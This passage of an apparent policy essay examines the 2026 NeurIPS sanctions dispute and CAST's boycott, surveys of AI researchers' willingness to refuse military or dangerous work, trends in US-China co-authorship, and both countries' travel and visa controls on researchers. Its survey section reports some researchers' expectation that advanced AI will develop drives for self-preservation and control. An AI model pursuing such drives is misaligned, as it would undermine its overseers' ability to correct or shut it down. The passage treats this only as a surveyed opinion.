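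By Thursday people outside China were refusing too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although she was neither a citizen of a sanctioned country nor employed by a listed institution. She called the policy absurd and unfair. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) includes a machine-written summary that names two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent who had declined senior roles, and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had declined to review. These refusals are less certain than Tan's because the summary is machine-written and wrongly places Huawei on the SDN list. NeurIPS posted a vague response on X that Thursday, without an apology.

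On Friday morning, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) joined in (Yicai Global, 2026). CAST is the country's largest federation of scientific societies, works under Communist Party leadership, and counts the China Computer Federation among its members. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it would accept no more applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST projects. CAST also accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

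CAST's measure was milder than much of the coverage suggested. It applied to CAST's own projects, not to every promotion or grant in China. CAST also promised to recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society evaluated it fairly, so authors had another way to get credit.

Later on Friday NeurIPS backed down and apologised for linking to a tool that covered far more than the law required, blaming a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). The foundation replaced the link with one to the SDN list. Institutions on that list remained barred, but the foundation said it would consider papers from institutions on the other lists. It described the corrected policy as consistent with its past practice and with that of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large American computing society.

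### What lasted after the apology

CAST kept its measures in place when NeurIPS apologised. In April a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit had been difficult, partly because co-authors in other countries and companies had their own constraints. Another Chinese scientist, who had served as an area chair overseeing reviewers, said that many colleagues would not submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The American rule had been in force for four days, but the fear of displeasing Chinese institutions lasted at least until submissions closed in May.

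CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how their meetings could compete better with foreign ones. Even Chinese scientists who stayed with NeurIPS wanted more independence. Lijun Wu, who served on the 2026 organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

The organisers later made the rule harder to interpret. In a revised handbook, NeurIPS (2026) cut the section on eligible institutions to one line referring readers to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury runs the sanctions lists. That section no longer included the sentence welcoming institutions on the other lists, so an author at Huawei who had missed the apology would have found little reassurance there.

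Chinese researchers still took part in the December meeting, which NeurIPS held in Sydney with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. The organising committee included people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, the founding head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes him as the first scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. Lidong Zhou gave one in 2024, but as the head of Microsoft's laboratory in Asia.

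The prizes also included work from China. 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) listed, among the runners-up and other highlighted papers, one by researchers from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California. So the boycott was not complete, and at least one collaboration between the two countries survived it. But a keynote speaker and a prize paper are little evidence of how many less prominent researchers, whom CAST's measures would have worried most, stayed away.

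The China Computer Federation does not seem to have carried out its threat to delist NeurIPS. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, shows NeurIPS with the federation's top rank and May 2026 deadlines, but the list is undated and may be older than the dispute. The federation had threatened to delist NeurIPS only if the conference did not correct its mistake, so it could drop the matter without losing face.

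The federation had downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, from its top rank to the second. Yet more than 4,000 of the papers submitted to IJCAI in 2026, over 60% of the total, came from China, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). The article concluded that the federation's rankings may matter less than people assume. That is reasonable, although many authors may have had papers well under way when they heard of the downgrade. A lower rank also carries no political message, so a scientist who ignores it may still hesitate to defy a patriotic boycott.

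### Solidarity or national blocs

The reversal can be read as scientists defending one another across borders. Tan's refusal is the clearest example, because she had nothing to gain from it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Some researchers wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction, and Zador and Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, favoured holding conferences outside the United States. The organising committee, most of whose members worked outside China, publicly distanced itself from the foundation's mistake.

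However, they sacrificed little, since reviewing is unpaid and many academics would like to do less of it. Only a few of the people known to have refused worked outside China, while NeurIPS had used more than 20,000 reviewers the year before. If Tan and a few dozen others had been the only objectors, their refusal would have had little effect on the conference.

On the other reading, one national bloc forced an organisation based in the other to back down. *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (王, 2026), an opinion article by the automation scientist Wang Fei-Yue, celebrated the campaign as a defence of China's academic sovereignty. China contributed enough to NeurIPS to make its threat credible. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that in 2025 China had overtaken the United States in NeurIPS papers, and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*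 gives mainland institutions only 12% to 15% of accepted papers, so the two analyses must have counted differently. But it also cites an estimate by The Economist that about half of the 2025 papers involved someone with a Chinese academic background.

The threat to withhold reviewers was probably more serious than the threat to withhold papers. A conference that receives fewer papers can accept a larger share of them, but it still needs people to review them, and NeurIPS had received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. In Belfield's terms, Chinese researchers had bargaining power because they could harm NeurIPS while suffering only tolerable harm themselves, and the China Computer Federation gave them a way to use that power together.

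The timing makes it less clear that CAST was the decisive force. NeurIPS apologised within hours of CAST's statement, but it had already responded on X the day before, so the organisers may have been preparing the correction before CAST acted. That first response came three days after NeurIPS published the rule and one day after the computer federation's call. NeurIPS may also have simply made a legal mistake, as it said. It could easily have corrected such a mistake after a complaint, whether or not the complaint came from Beijing.

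The most likely explanation combines these. The Chinese bodies put pressure on NeurIPS to correct the error, colleagues abroad made it harder to dismiss the protest as merely Chinese, and the law allowed NeurIPS to back down, which was essential. The China Computer Federation had asked for equal rights for all institutions, but NeurIPS did not grant them to those on the SDN list. Wang mentions an earlier complaint that in 2025 NeurIPS accepted papers by Russian authors and then rejected them because of where the authors worked. Russia supplies far fewer papers and reviewers than China, and its scientists were subject to a part of the rule that the foundation believed it had to keep.

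Neither the boycott nor the apology shows many people keeping a commitment that their own government wanted them to drop. Chinese scientists who joined the boycott were doing what bodies close to their government had asked. Researchers in the United States who objected were opposing their government's sanctions, which is closer to cross-border solidarity, but they took little visible risk. Chinese researchers faced a harder choice in May, when they had to decide whether to submit papers despite pressure from CAST. Those who submitted kept up contact despite that pressure, although the prestige of a NeurIPS paper may have been enough to motivate them.

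All of them protected the right to publish and meet. None of the demands concerned how fast anyone should build AI or with what safeguards.

### What a code of ethics can enforce without a licence

Professional bodies could also try to restrain their members directly, by agreeing that certain work is unacceptable and punishing those who do it. In medicine such rules have force because a medical board can take away the licence a doctor needs to practise. An association without that power can only expel its members. James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, had left the APA by 2006, so its ethics committee could not discipline him. Licensing restrains people only if the board is willing to use its power. The Texas licensing board could have ended Mitchell's practice there, but in 2011 it dismissed a complaint against him.

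Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but abandoned it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM and the IEEE have codes of ethics and can expel members who break them. An expelled member loses some standing but can keep working at the same company.

Conferences have a stronger sanction because academics need publications, especially doctoral students, whose careers can depend on a few papers. NeurIPS says in its code of ethics that it does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". If authors break the code, the organisers can reject or withdraw their paper, remove them from the reviewing system, report them to their employers, share their names with related conferences and restrict them at future meetings. Unlike nearly all other rules about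 AI, this one applies equally to authors in Beijing and Boston.

The words "primary goal" leave out much research with military uses. A better method for recognising objects in photographs may help a missile find its target, but its author can truthfully describe it as a general advance. The code also cannot stop work that nobody submits. Military laboratories keep their most sensitive results secret, and frontier AI companies can sell a product without publishing how they made it. If NeurIPS refused papers on, say, AI systems that improve themselves, the companies could still do the research and announce the results on their own websites. The rule would mostly restrain universities, which are not building the most powerful systems.

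Licensing would also bind company staff, because their right to work would depend on following the rules. But the licensing board would almost certainly answer to a government. In a race, that government could revoke an engineer's licence for sharing safety research with the other side as well as for building something dangerous.

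## What AI researchers say they would do

No professional body can force AI researchers to refuse dangerous work, so whether they refuse depends on their own beliefs and what they are willing to give up. Surveys suggest most researchers oppose some military uses of AI and want more work on safety. They agree much less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and few respondents work in China.

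### Work for the military

The most detailed answers about refusal are seven years old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They wrote to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Just over half of the respondents worked in North America, a third in Europe and 12% in Asia.

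One question was whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, defined as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Similar questions covered surveillance technology for intelligence agencies and algorithms for military storage and transport, and each respondent saw two of the three. Those who opposed an application then chose from a list what they would do if their own organisation had decided to research it.

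| Application | Strongly opposed | Somewhat opposed | Opponents who would resign or threaten to | The same people as a share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Surveillance | 20% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 8% | 18% | 2% |

Researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons chose milder actions more often. Among them, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 69% would raise their concerns with a superior, 61% would sign a petition and 40% would join a public protest. Only about 1% would do nothing.

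The 31% represents about 95 people, who ticked a single option that covered both resigning and threatening to resign. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and the answers don't separate the two. People who reply to a survey on ethics may care more about ethics than people who ignore the survey. About 2,000 of the researchers invited would have seen the weapons question. On the extreme assumption that no nonrespondent would have resigned or threatened to, the share would fall to about 5%.

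The questions also did not cover what respondents would do if a rival country, such as China or the United States, were already building the same weapons. The answers therefore cannot show whether this opposition would persist under the national-defence exception.

Differences by country are harder to interpret. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), respondents with a first degree from China averaged −0.89 on autonomous weapons, against −1.24 for those with one from the United States. The Chinese-educated group slightly favoured surveillance work (0.21) and the American-educated group slightly opposed it (−0.34), but the American-educated group was more supportive of military logistics. Each group had only about 40 to 70 people, so the gap on weapons could easily be due to chance. Very few respondents worked in China, so these comparisons are a poor guide to what staff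 there would do.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they would trust organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). American-educated respondents gave the Chinese government 0.14, while Chinese-educated respondents gave it 1.30, though only 14 of them answered. Both groups gave the American government about 1 and an international research organisation like CERN about 2.1, so researchers from either country might trust the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose more than they trust their own governments.

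### Whether researchers fear the same thing

In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The questionnaire described such research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Researchers can want this without fearing a catastrophe, and generals can want it because it would make weapons more reliable.

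For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, to ask about catastrophic risks from AI, and 111 (10%) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and Field compared them by profession, not by country. 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

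The answers fell into two clusters. In one, people expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own, thought they could always turn it off, and wanted AGI sooner. In the other, people expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

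This disagreement affects whether researchers have a reason to cooperate with rivals. Those who fear losing control of AI do, but those who expect a powerful and obedient tool may worry mainly about who owns it, and will then find it natural to see AI development as a race.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found much less concern about extinction. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. About 7.6% began the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents worked in 92 countries, including the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), but the survey was only in English. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, 4% named aligning or controlling AI, and 11% named malicious use. Only 0.2%, seven or eight people, named geopolitics.

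These results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Someone could hold that view and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. But their own question misses everyone whose second greatest worry is extinction. AI has also advanced a great deal since mid-2024, and opinions may have changed.

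Researchers closer to the frontier seem more alarmed, at least about AI that does AI research. Some fear this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a better one faster than the last. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 put automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of the interviewees had written on related subjects or been recommended by other participants, so they had probably thought about the danger more than most of their colleagues.

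The same people disagreed about what to do. Like the socialists at Stuttgart, they found it easier to agree on a danger than on when to act. The interviewers asked about red lines, meaning limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Some participants objected that a precise limit, such as a test score, would soon stop reflecting the real danger, while a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Others thought a limit set too early would block useful work. Almost all preferred measures that make companies reveal more about their progress. Such disclosure would help, but it would not commit anyone to stop.

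### What Chinese scientists say

Field and colleagues report widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion among Chinese researchers, but warn that their data are limited. Their main source is one professor from China, who said that people on the social network Weibo thought such an explosion was years away and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. All five companies they counted as frontier developers were American-owned.

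More recent reports suggest that interest has grown. *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, a WIRED article from June 2026, describes a large Beijing conference with sessions on AI that improves itself. The same month, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Neither report shows how likely Chinese researchers think an intelligence explosion is, but the professor's description of companies as interested only in applications no longer fits DeepSeek.

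Several senior scientists have warned of extreme risks from AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence and collected the most encouraging statements it could find, so its list is not evidence of how common such views are.

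*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, looks more closely at three others. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 call to pause the largest training runs, but later said the right response to danger was to build better defences rather than slow down.

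The essay gives reasons to trust such statements and to doubt them. Prominent Chinese scientists rarely contradict Communist Party guidelines, and some may be repeating a message from officials. They can speak more freely where the leadership has not settled its policy. Some may also talk about safety to look farsighted, and Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. But the scientists made most of these remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to reassure foreigners.

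The research a scientist's institution pays for is better evidence than what the scientist says. Zhou's laboratory runs one of China's largest safety research programmes, while Huang's academy has produced little of it. Western statements need the same check, since some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed thought American companies had a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems could do.

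In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng said in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that safety should come first. A scientist can evidently hold this view in public without defying the state, so the interview doesn't show whether Zeng would keep to it if the state's position changed. The same is true of Xiao at Tsinghua University, who argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that working together on safety serves both countries. Xi Jinping has also called for international cooperation.

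Younger people in Chinese AI may be less worried. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The students ranked AI last among possible threats to human existence, but 61% thought safe AI required cooperation between China and the United States. They were students of all kinds, not AI researchers, and they gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them answer cautiously.

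### From intention to action

If 31% of the researchers at an AI company resigned or credibly threatened to, its managers would have to respond. Resignations over military contracts have been far rarer, and the more than 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 petition did not promise to stop work.

The employer in the questionnaire had openly decided to research autonomous weapons, while work on general-purpose models seldom presents such a clear choice. The most popular form of refusal was avoiding the project, and employers can respond to that by giving the work to somebody else.

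Resigning is also harder than ticking a box in a survey, because a researcher may lose unvested shares, or the right to stay in the country if their visa depends on the job. The British survey that Belfield cites found that some people leave anyway, but those who leave one at a time put little pressure on anyone.

Competition can also persuade worried people to keep building AI. Frontier company staff told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist has made automated researchers one of the company's main aims. A startup founder said in another interview that the companies want to beat each other and that holding a model back is expensive. An employee who accepts this may conclude that resigning would only leave the work to someone less careful.

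Finally, survey respondents said what they would do as individuals, but most protests depend on what colleagues do. Someone who would resign alongside 500 others may not resign alone. The surveys could also underestimate participation as well as overestimate it, because a protest that starts well can win over people who had not expected to join.

### A survey of both countries

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and how best to address them. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks some unexpected agreement might emerge. No such survey appears to have been published by early December 2026. Existing studies are poor substitutes. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 17 said they were from Asia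 and nine said they worked for frontier AI companies.

Answers to Finke's questions would show whether the two groups fear the same things. To test solidarity, researchers would also have to be asked what specific work they would refuse and what they think the other side would do, since an assurance game depends on expectations. Researchers in each country could estimate how many of 100 colleagues in the other country would refuse, for example, to train a system that automates AI research. Comparing these estimates with the other side's answers would show whether either group had underestimated the other's willingness to refuse. If so, publishing the results might make both groups more willing to cooperate.

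The survey could measure how many researchers would make an exception for national defence by telling a random half of the respondents that the rival country had already begun the work. If far fewer of them than of the other half say they would refuse, the commitment to refuse is weak during a race, when it matters most. The survey should also include separate questions about resigning and threatening to resign, and a question about what evidence would convince respondents that the rival country had stopped.

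Honest answers would be hard to get, especially from Chinese researchers asked by a foreign team about defying their employers or the state. A list experiment would help, because respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement without revealing who they are. But the method needs hundreds of respondents in each country, and the researchers who build frontier models, whose answers matter most, are few and hard to recruit.

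## How far American and Chinese AI researchers still work together

To judge whether colleagues in Beijing would keep a promise, an American researcher needs to know some of them, or at least know people who do. Writing papers together is one way to get acquainted, and because the papers are public, they can be counted. The counts are hard to interpret because AI research has grown so fast that nearly every total has risen.

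### Joint papers and what chance would predict

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to separate how close two countries are from how large they are. They used almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to build yearly networks linking countries whose researchers had written papers together. A second set of networks recorded how often countries cited each other's work.

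Raw totals make large countries look close to everyone. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote only 52. But those 52 were about 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore estimated how many joint papers each pair of countries would produce by chance. For each year they generated 500 random networks that kept, on average, every country's total of joint papers and its number of partner countries, but otherwise shuffled who worked with whom. Each pair then gets a score:

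z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

The expected number is the average across the random networks, and the standard deviation measures how much the number varies among them. A score above 2 means two countries work together much more than chance would predict, and a negative score means they work together less than chance would predict.

Suppose two countries write 900 joint papers when the number expected by chance is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Their score is −2. If they later write 2,500 when the expected number is 3,000, with a standard deviation of 100, their score is −5. The score falls even though they write almost three times as many papers together, because they are further below the number expected for their size.

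The numbers above are invented, but roughly the same thing happened between the United States and China. Researchers in the two countries have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries since 2008, and the total kept rising. But from 2000 to 2021, both their joint papers and their citations of each other increased more slowly than chance would predict. Two other ways of randomising the networks gave the same result.

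Politics may not be the main reason. The shortfall was already growing in the early 2000s, long before either government talked of an AI race. Collaboration among most of the top producers of AI research declined in the same way, even among the largest producers within the European Union, which are on friendly terms. A large research community offers plenty of partners at home. The score also exaggerates the trend somewhat, because a constant percentage shortfall becomes more statistically significant as the number of papers grows.

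Researchers in other countries may indirectly connect American and Chinese AI researchers. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and more distant from China. An American and a Chinese researcher who have never met may therefore share a co-author in Paris or Toronto.

### Machine learning since 2020

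The data on polarization stop before ChatGPT and before the American controls on chip exports to China in 2022. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences up to 2024. For each paper, they calculated the share of author pairs who worked in different countries. A paper with three authors in China and one in the United States scores 50%, because three of its six author pairs cross the border.

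The machine learning score for 2020 to 2024 was about 5%, far below the scores for the other four subfields. China and the United States accounted for about 8% of the subfield's international collaboration, compared with about 12% across all five. American machine learning researchers worked more with Britain and with Germany than with China.

Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the two governments caused the fall, but they did not test this. The size of the fall is also in doubt. The share of machine learning papers with at least one author employed by a company reportedly dropped to 11.4% in the same years, which is hard to believe when companies were investing so heavily in the field. Gaps in the records of where authors worked would lower both figures. For example, the study's list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the paper that introduced PyTorch,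 a software library developed at Facebook.

A more direct count shows a much smaller change. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports that WIRED examined papers from NeurIPS, the conference at the centre of the 2026 sanctions dispute, and found that 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) involved both American and Chinese laboratories. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 did (3.0%). The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found that each country was still the other's most frequent partner in AI research, although the number of joint papers had grown by 3%, much less than in earlier years.

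American and Chinese researchers therefore still work together, but a randomly chosen AI researcher is probably less likely than before to have a co-author in the other country. We can also learn little from these figures about frontier AI companies, which publish only part of their work. WIRED found Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, in 106 Chinese papers, but people can build on a model for years without learning what its makers would refuse to do.

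AI research seems to have more impact when American and Chinese researchers work together. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) found this advantage in an analysis of more than five million AI papers, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Some of the advantage may reflect who collaborates, since well-known scientists find foreign partners more easily.

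### What scientists lost after 1914

The First World War broke scientific ties between countries, and an Allied boycott prolonged the break, which allowed economists to measure the harm. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign research before the war with those who had relied on leading research from home. It defined leading research by how often it was cited, for example as the top 1% of papers. The war disrupted everyone's work, so a larger decline among the first group would suggest that losing access to foreign research did additional harm.

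After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that led to Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Scientists also cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar.

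This comparison shows how much worse one group did than the other, not the total harm to science. It is also valid only if the war did not harm the first group more for other reasons, such as greater demand for their skills in weapons work. In 1914, scientists relied on printed journals and the post to share ideas. A student in Beijing can now read a paper from California on the day it appears, so losing a co-author does less harm than it did then. This does not apply to unpublished methods, which spread mainly when people talk or change jobs.

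A break between American and Chinese researchers that made them less productive would slow safety research and leave each country with fewer people who could explain what the other fears. Those are drawbacks even for someone who might welcome the break because it would slow AI development.

### China's controls on its AI staff

The people building China's most advanced models may now need the state's permission to meet foreign colleagues abroad. Published regulations cover only part of this, and press reports about particular companies rely largely on anonymous sources.

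| Date | Reported or published control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff surrender passports, and officials advise AI executives not to visit the United States | Press reports, not officially confirmed |
| May 2026 | Top AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
| 1 July 2026 | New limits on sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports | Published regulation |
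| 15 September 2026 | Authorities may stop people who break technology export rules from leaving China | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval to travel | Anonymous sources |

The approval requirement applies to people in advanced AI work whom officials consider strategically important, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long restricted travel by academics and by executives of state-owned companies, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), so the requirement extended existing controls to private AI firms. The requirement reportedly covers founders and executives as well as researchers, but nobody outside the system knows how officials choose them.

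The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked senior staff to hand over their passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. It is often unclear whether the company or the government decided this. The first case, at DeepSeek, came soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025, though the article dates it to "earlier this year". The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates the related advice against travel to the United States to March 2025. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would leak technical information, or that the United States would detain executives to gain leverage over China.

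On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from anonymous sources, that the travel controls now covered some families. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives needed approval even for short trips. It was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted employee's family.

The published regulations are narrower. One set, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July. The lawyers Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it as China's first systematic administrative regulations on the subject. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, it limits sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging cross-border training when these involve prohibited exports. Presenting a published paper at a conference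 does not obviously fall under any of these limits.

The other regulation, which Xinhua announced in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country. Two other lawyers, Song and Guan, explain that it applies only if the citizen has broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. A person's occupation or employer is not enough, so the regulation cannot by itself justify making everyone in a senior AI job ask for permission. The legal basis for the reported approval system is unclear. But DLA Piper notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these exit bans have no fixed time limit.

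Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. A Chinese engineer who discusses an unpublished safety technique with an American might worry that a prosecutor would call the discussion a technology export. Avoiding the conversation is the safest choice, even if no official would have objected to it.

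A state that requires researchers to get approval for travel can still let chosen people take part in official dialogue. Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, these people may have influence at home because officials trust them. But Americans who meet them will find it harder to tell personal convictions from approved positions, and will seldom meet the less senior engineers who might refuse to do something dangerous.

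### The China Initiative and its effects

The United States has pressured its own scientists mostly through investigations and funding. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. The department ended it in February 2022, after several cases had collapsed and critics had said it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Chen moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

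In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes among US-based scientists. They matched 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 whose foreign colleagues all came from other countries. The two groups had similar funding, output and fields before the tensions began. They then compared how each group's funding and research topics changed from 2019 onwards, so that changes affecting all scientists would cancel out.

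Scientists with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They were also more likely to change topics, which the study measured by how far the journals they cited differed from those cited in their earlier papers. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group.

Changing topics seemed to help. Among scientists who made larger changes, those with Chinese co-authors lost no more federal funding than the comparison group did. But scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers and those in politically sensitive fields had no such protection, even though they had the strongest reasons to move away from a sensitive subject.

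The study covers science and engineering as a whole, not AI alone, and its ethnicity labels are guesses based on names. It cannot show whether scientists applied for fewer grants or reviewers rejected more of their applications. It also cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of everything else that happened after 2018, including the pandemic, which closed China's borders and could have hurt people with Chinese partners more than others. Still, these scientists had formed their ties when both governments encouraged collaboration, and they later suffered for it. A young AI researcher deciding whether to work with someone in Shanghai has reason to wonder how the collaboration will be viewed in ten years.

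Restrictions on visas and hiring outlasted the China Initiative. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military, and the Biden administration kept it. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a \$100,000 charge on new applications for people outside the country seeking an H-1B, the main work visa for skilled staff. The charge was initially set to last a year. A Florida law restricted how the state's public universities could hire people from seven countries, including China.

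American export rules can also affect people who already have jobs. The rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California as exporting it to that person's country. If a future order like the June 2026 ban on foreigners using Anthropic's most advanced models covered employees, Chinese citizens at a company could lose access to systems they had helped to build.

### Chinese-born researchers in American companies

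Researchers who studied in China and now work at American institutions could be the strongest remaining link between the two countries' AI communities. The think tank MacroPolo, counting NeurIPS authors, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those from China have former classmates at Chinese companies and can follow Chinese debates without a translation. They may be able to tell an American manager whether a Chinese scientist's warning about AI reflects a long-held view or a recent change in the official line.

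Most leading Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. But far fewer newcomers seem to be arriving. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though this figure covers all countries, not just China. Even a large community of Chinese researchers will gradually lose its recent contacts in China if few new people join it.

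The same friendships can make these researchers look like a security risk. A government worried about stolen models will look especially closely at an engineer who has family in China and regularly talks to people at DeepSeek. This concern is not always prejudice, because Chinese authorities could put pressure on the engineer's relatives. But if a company treats every such contact as suspicious, its staff will learn to avoid them all, including those that might have helped each side understand the other's intentions.

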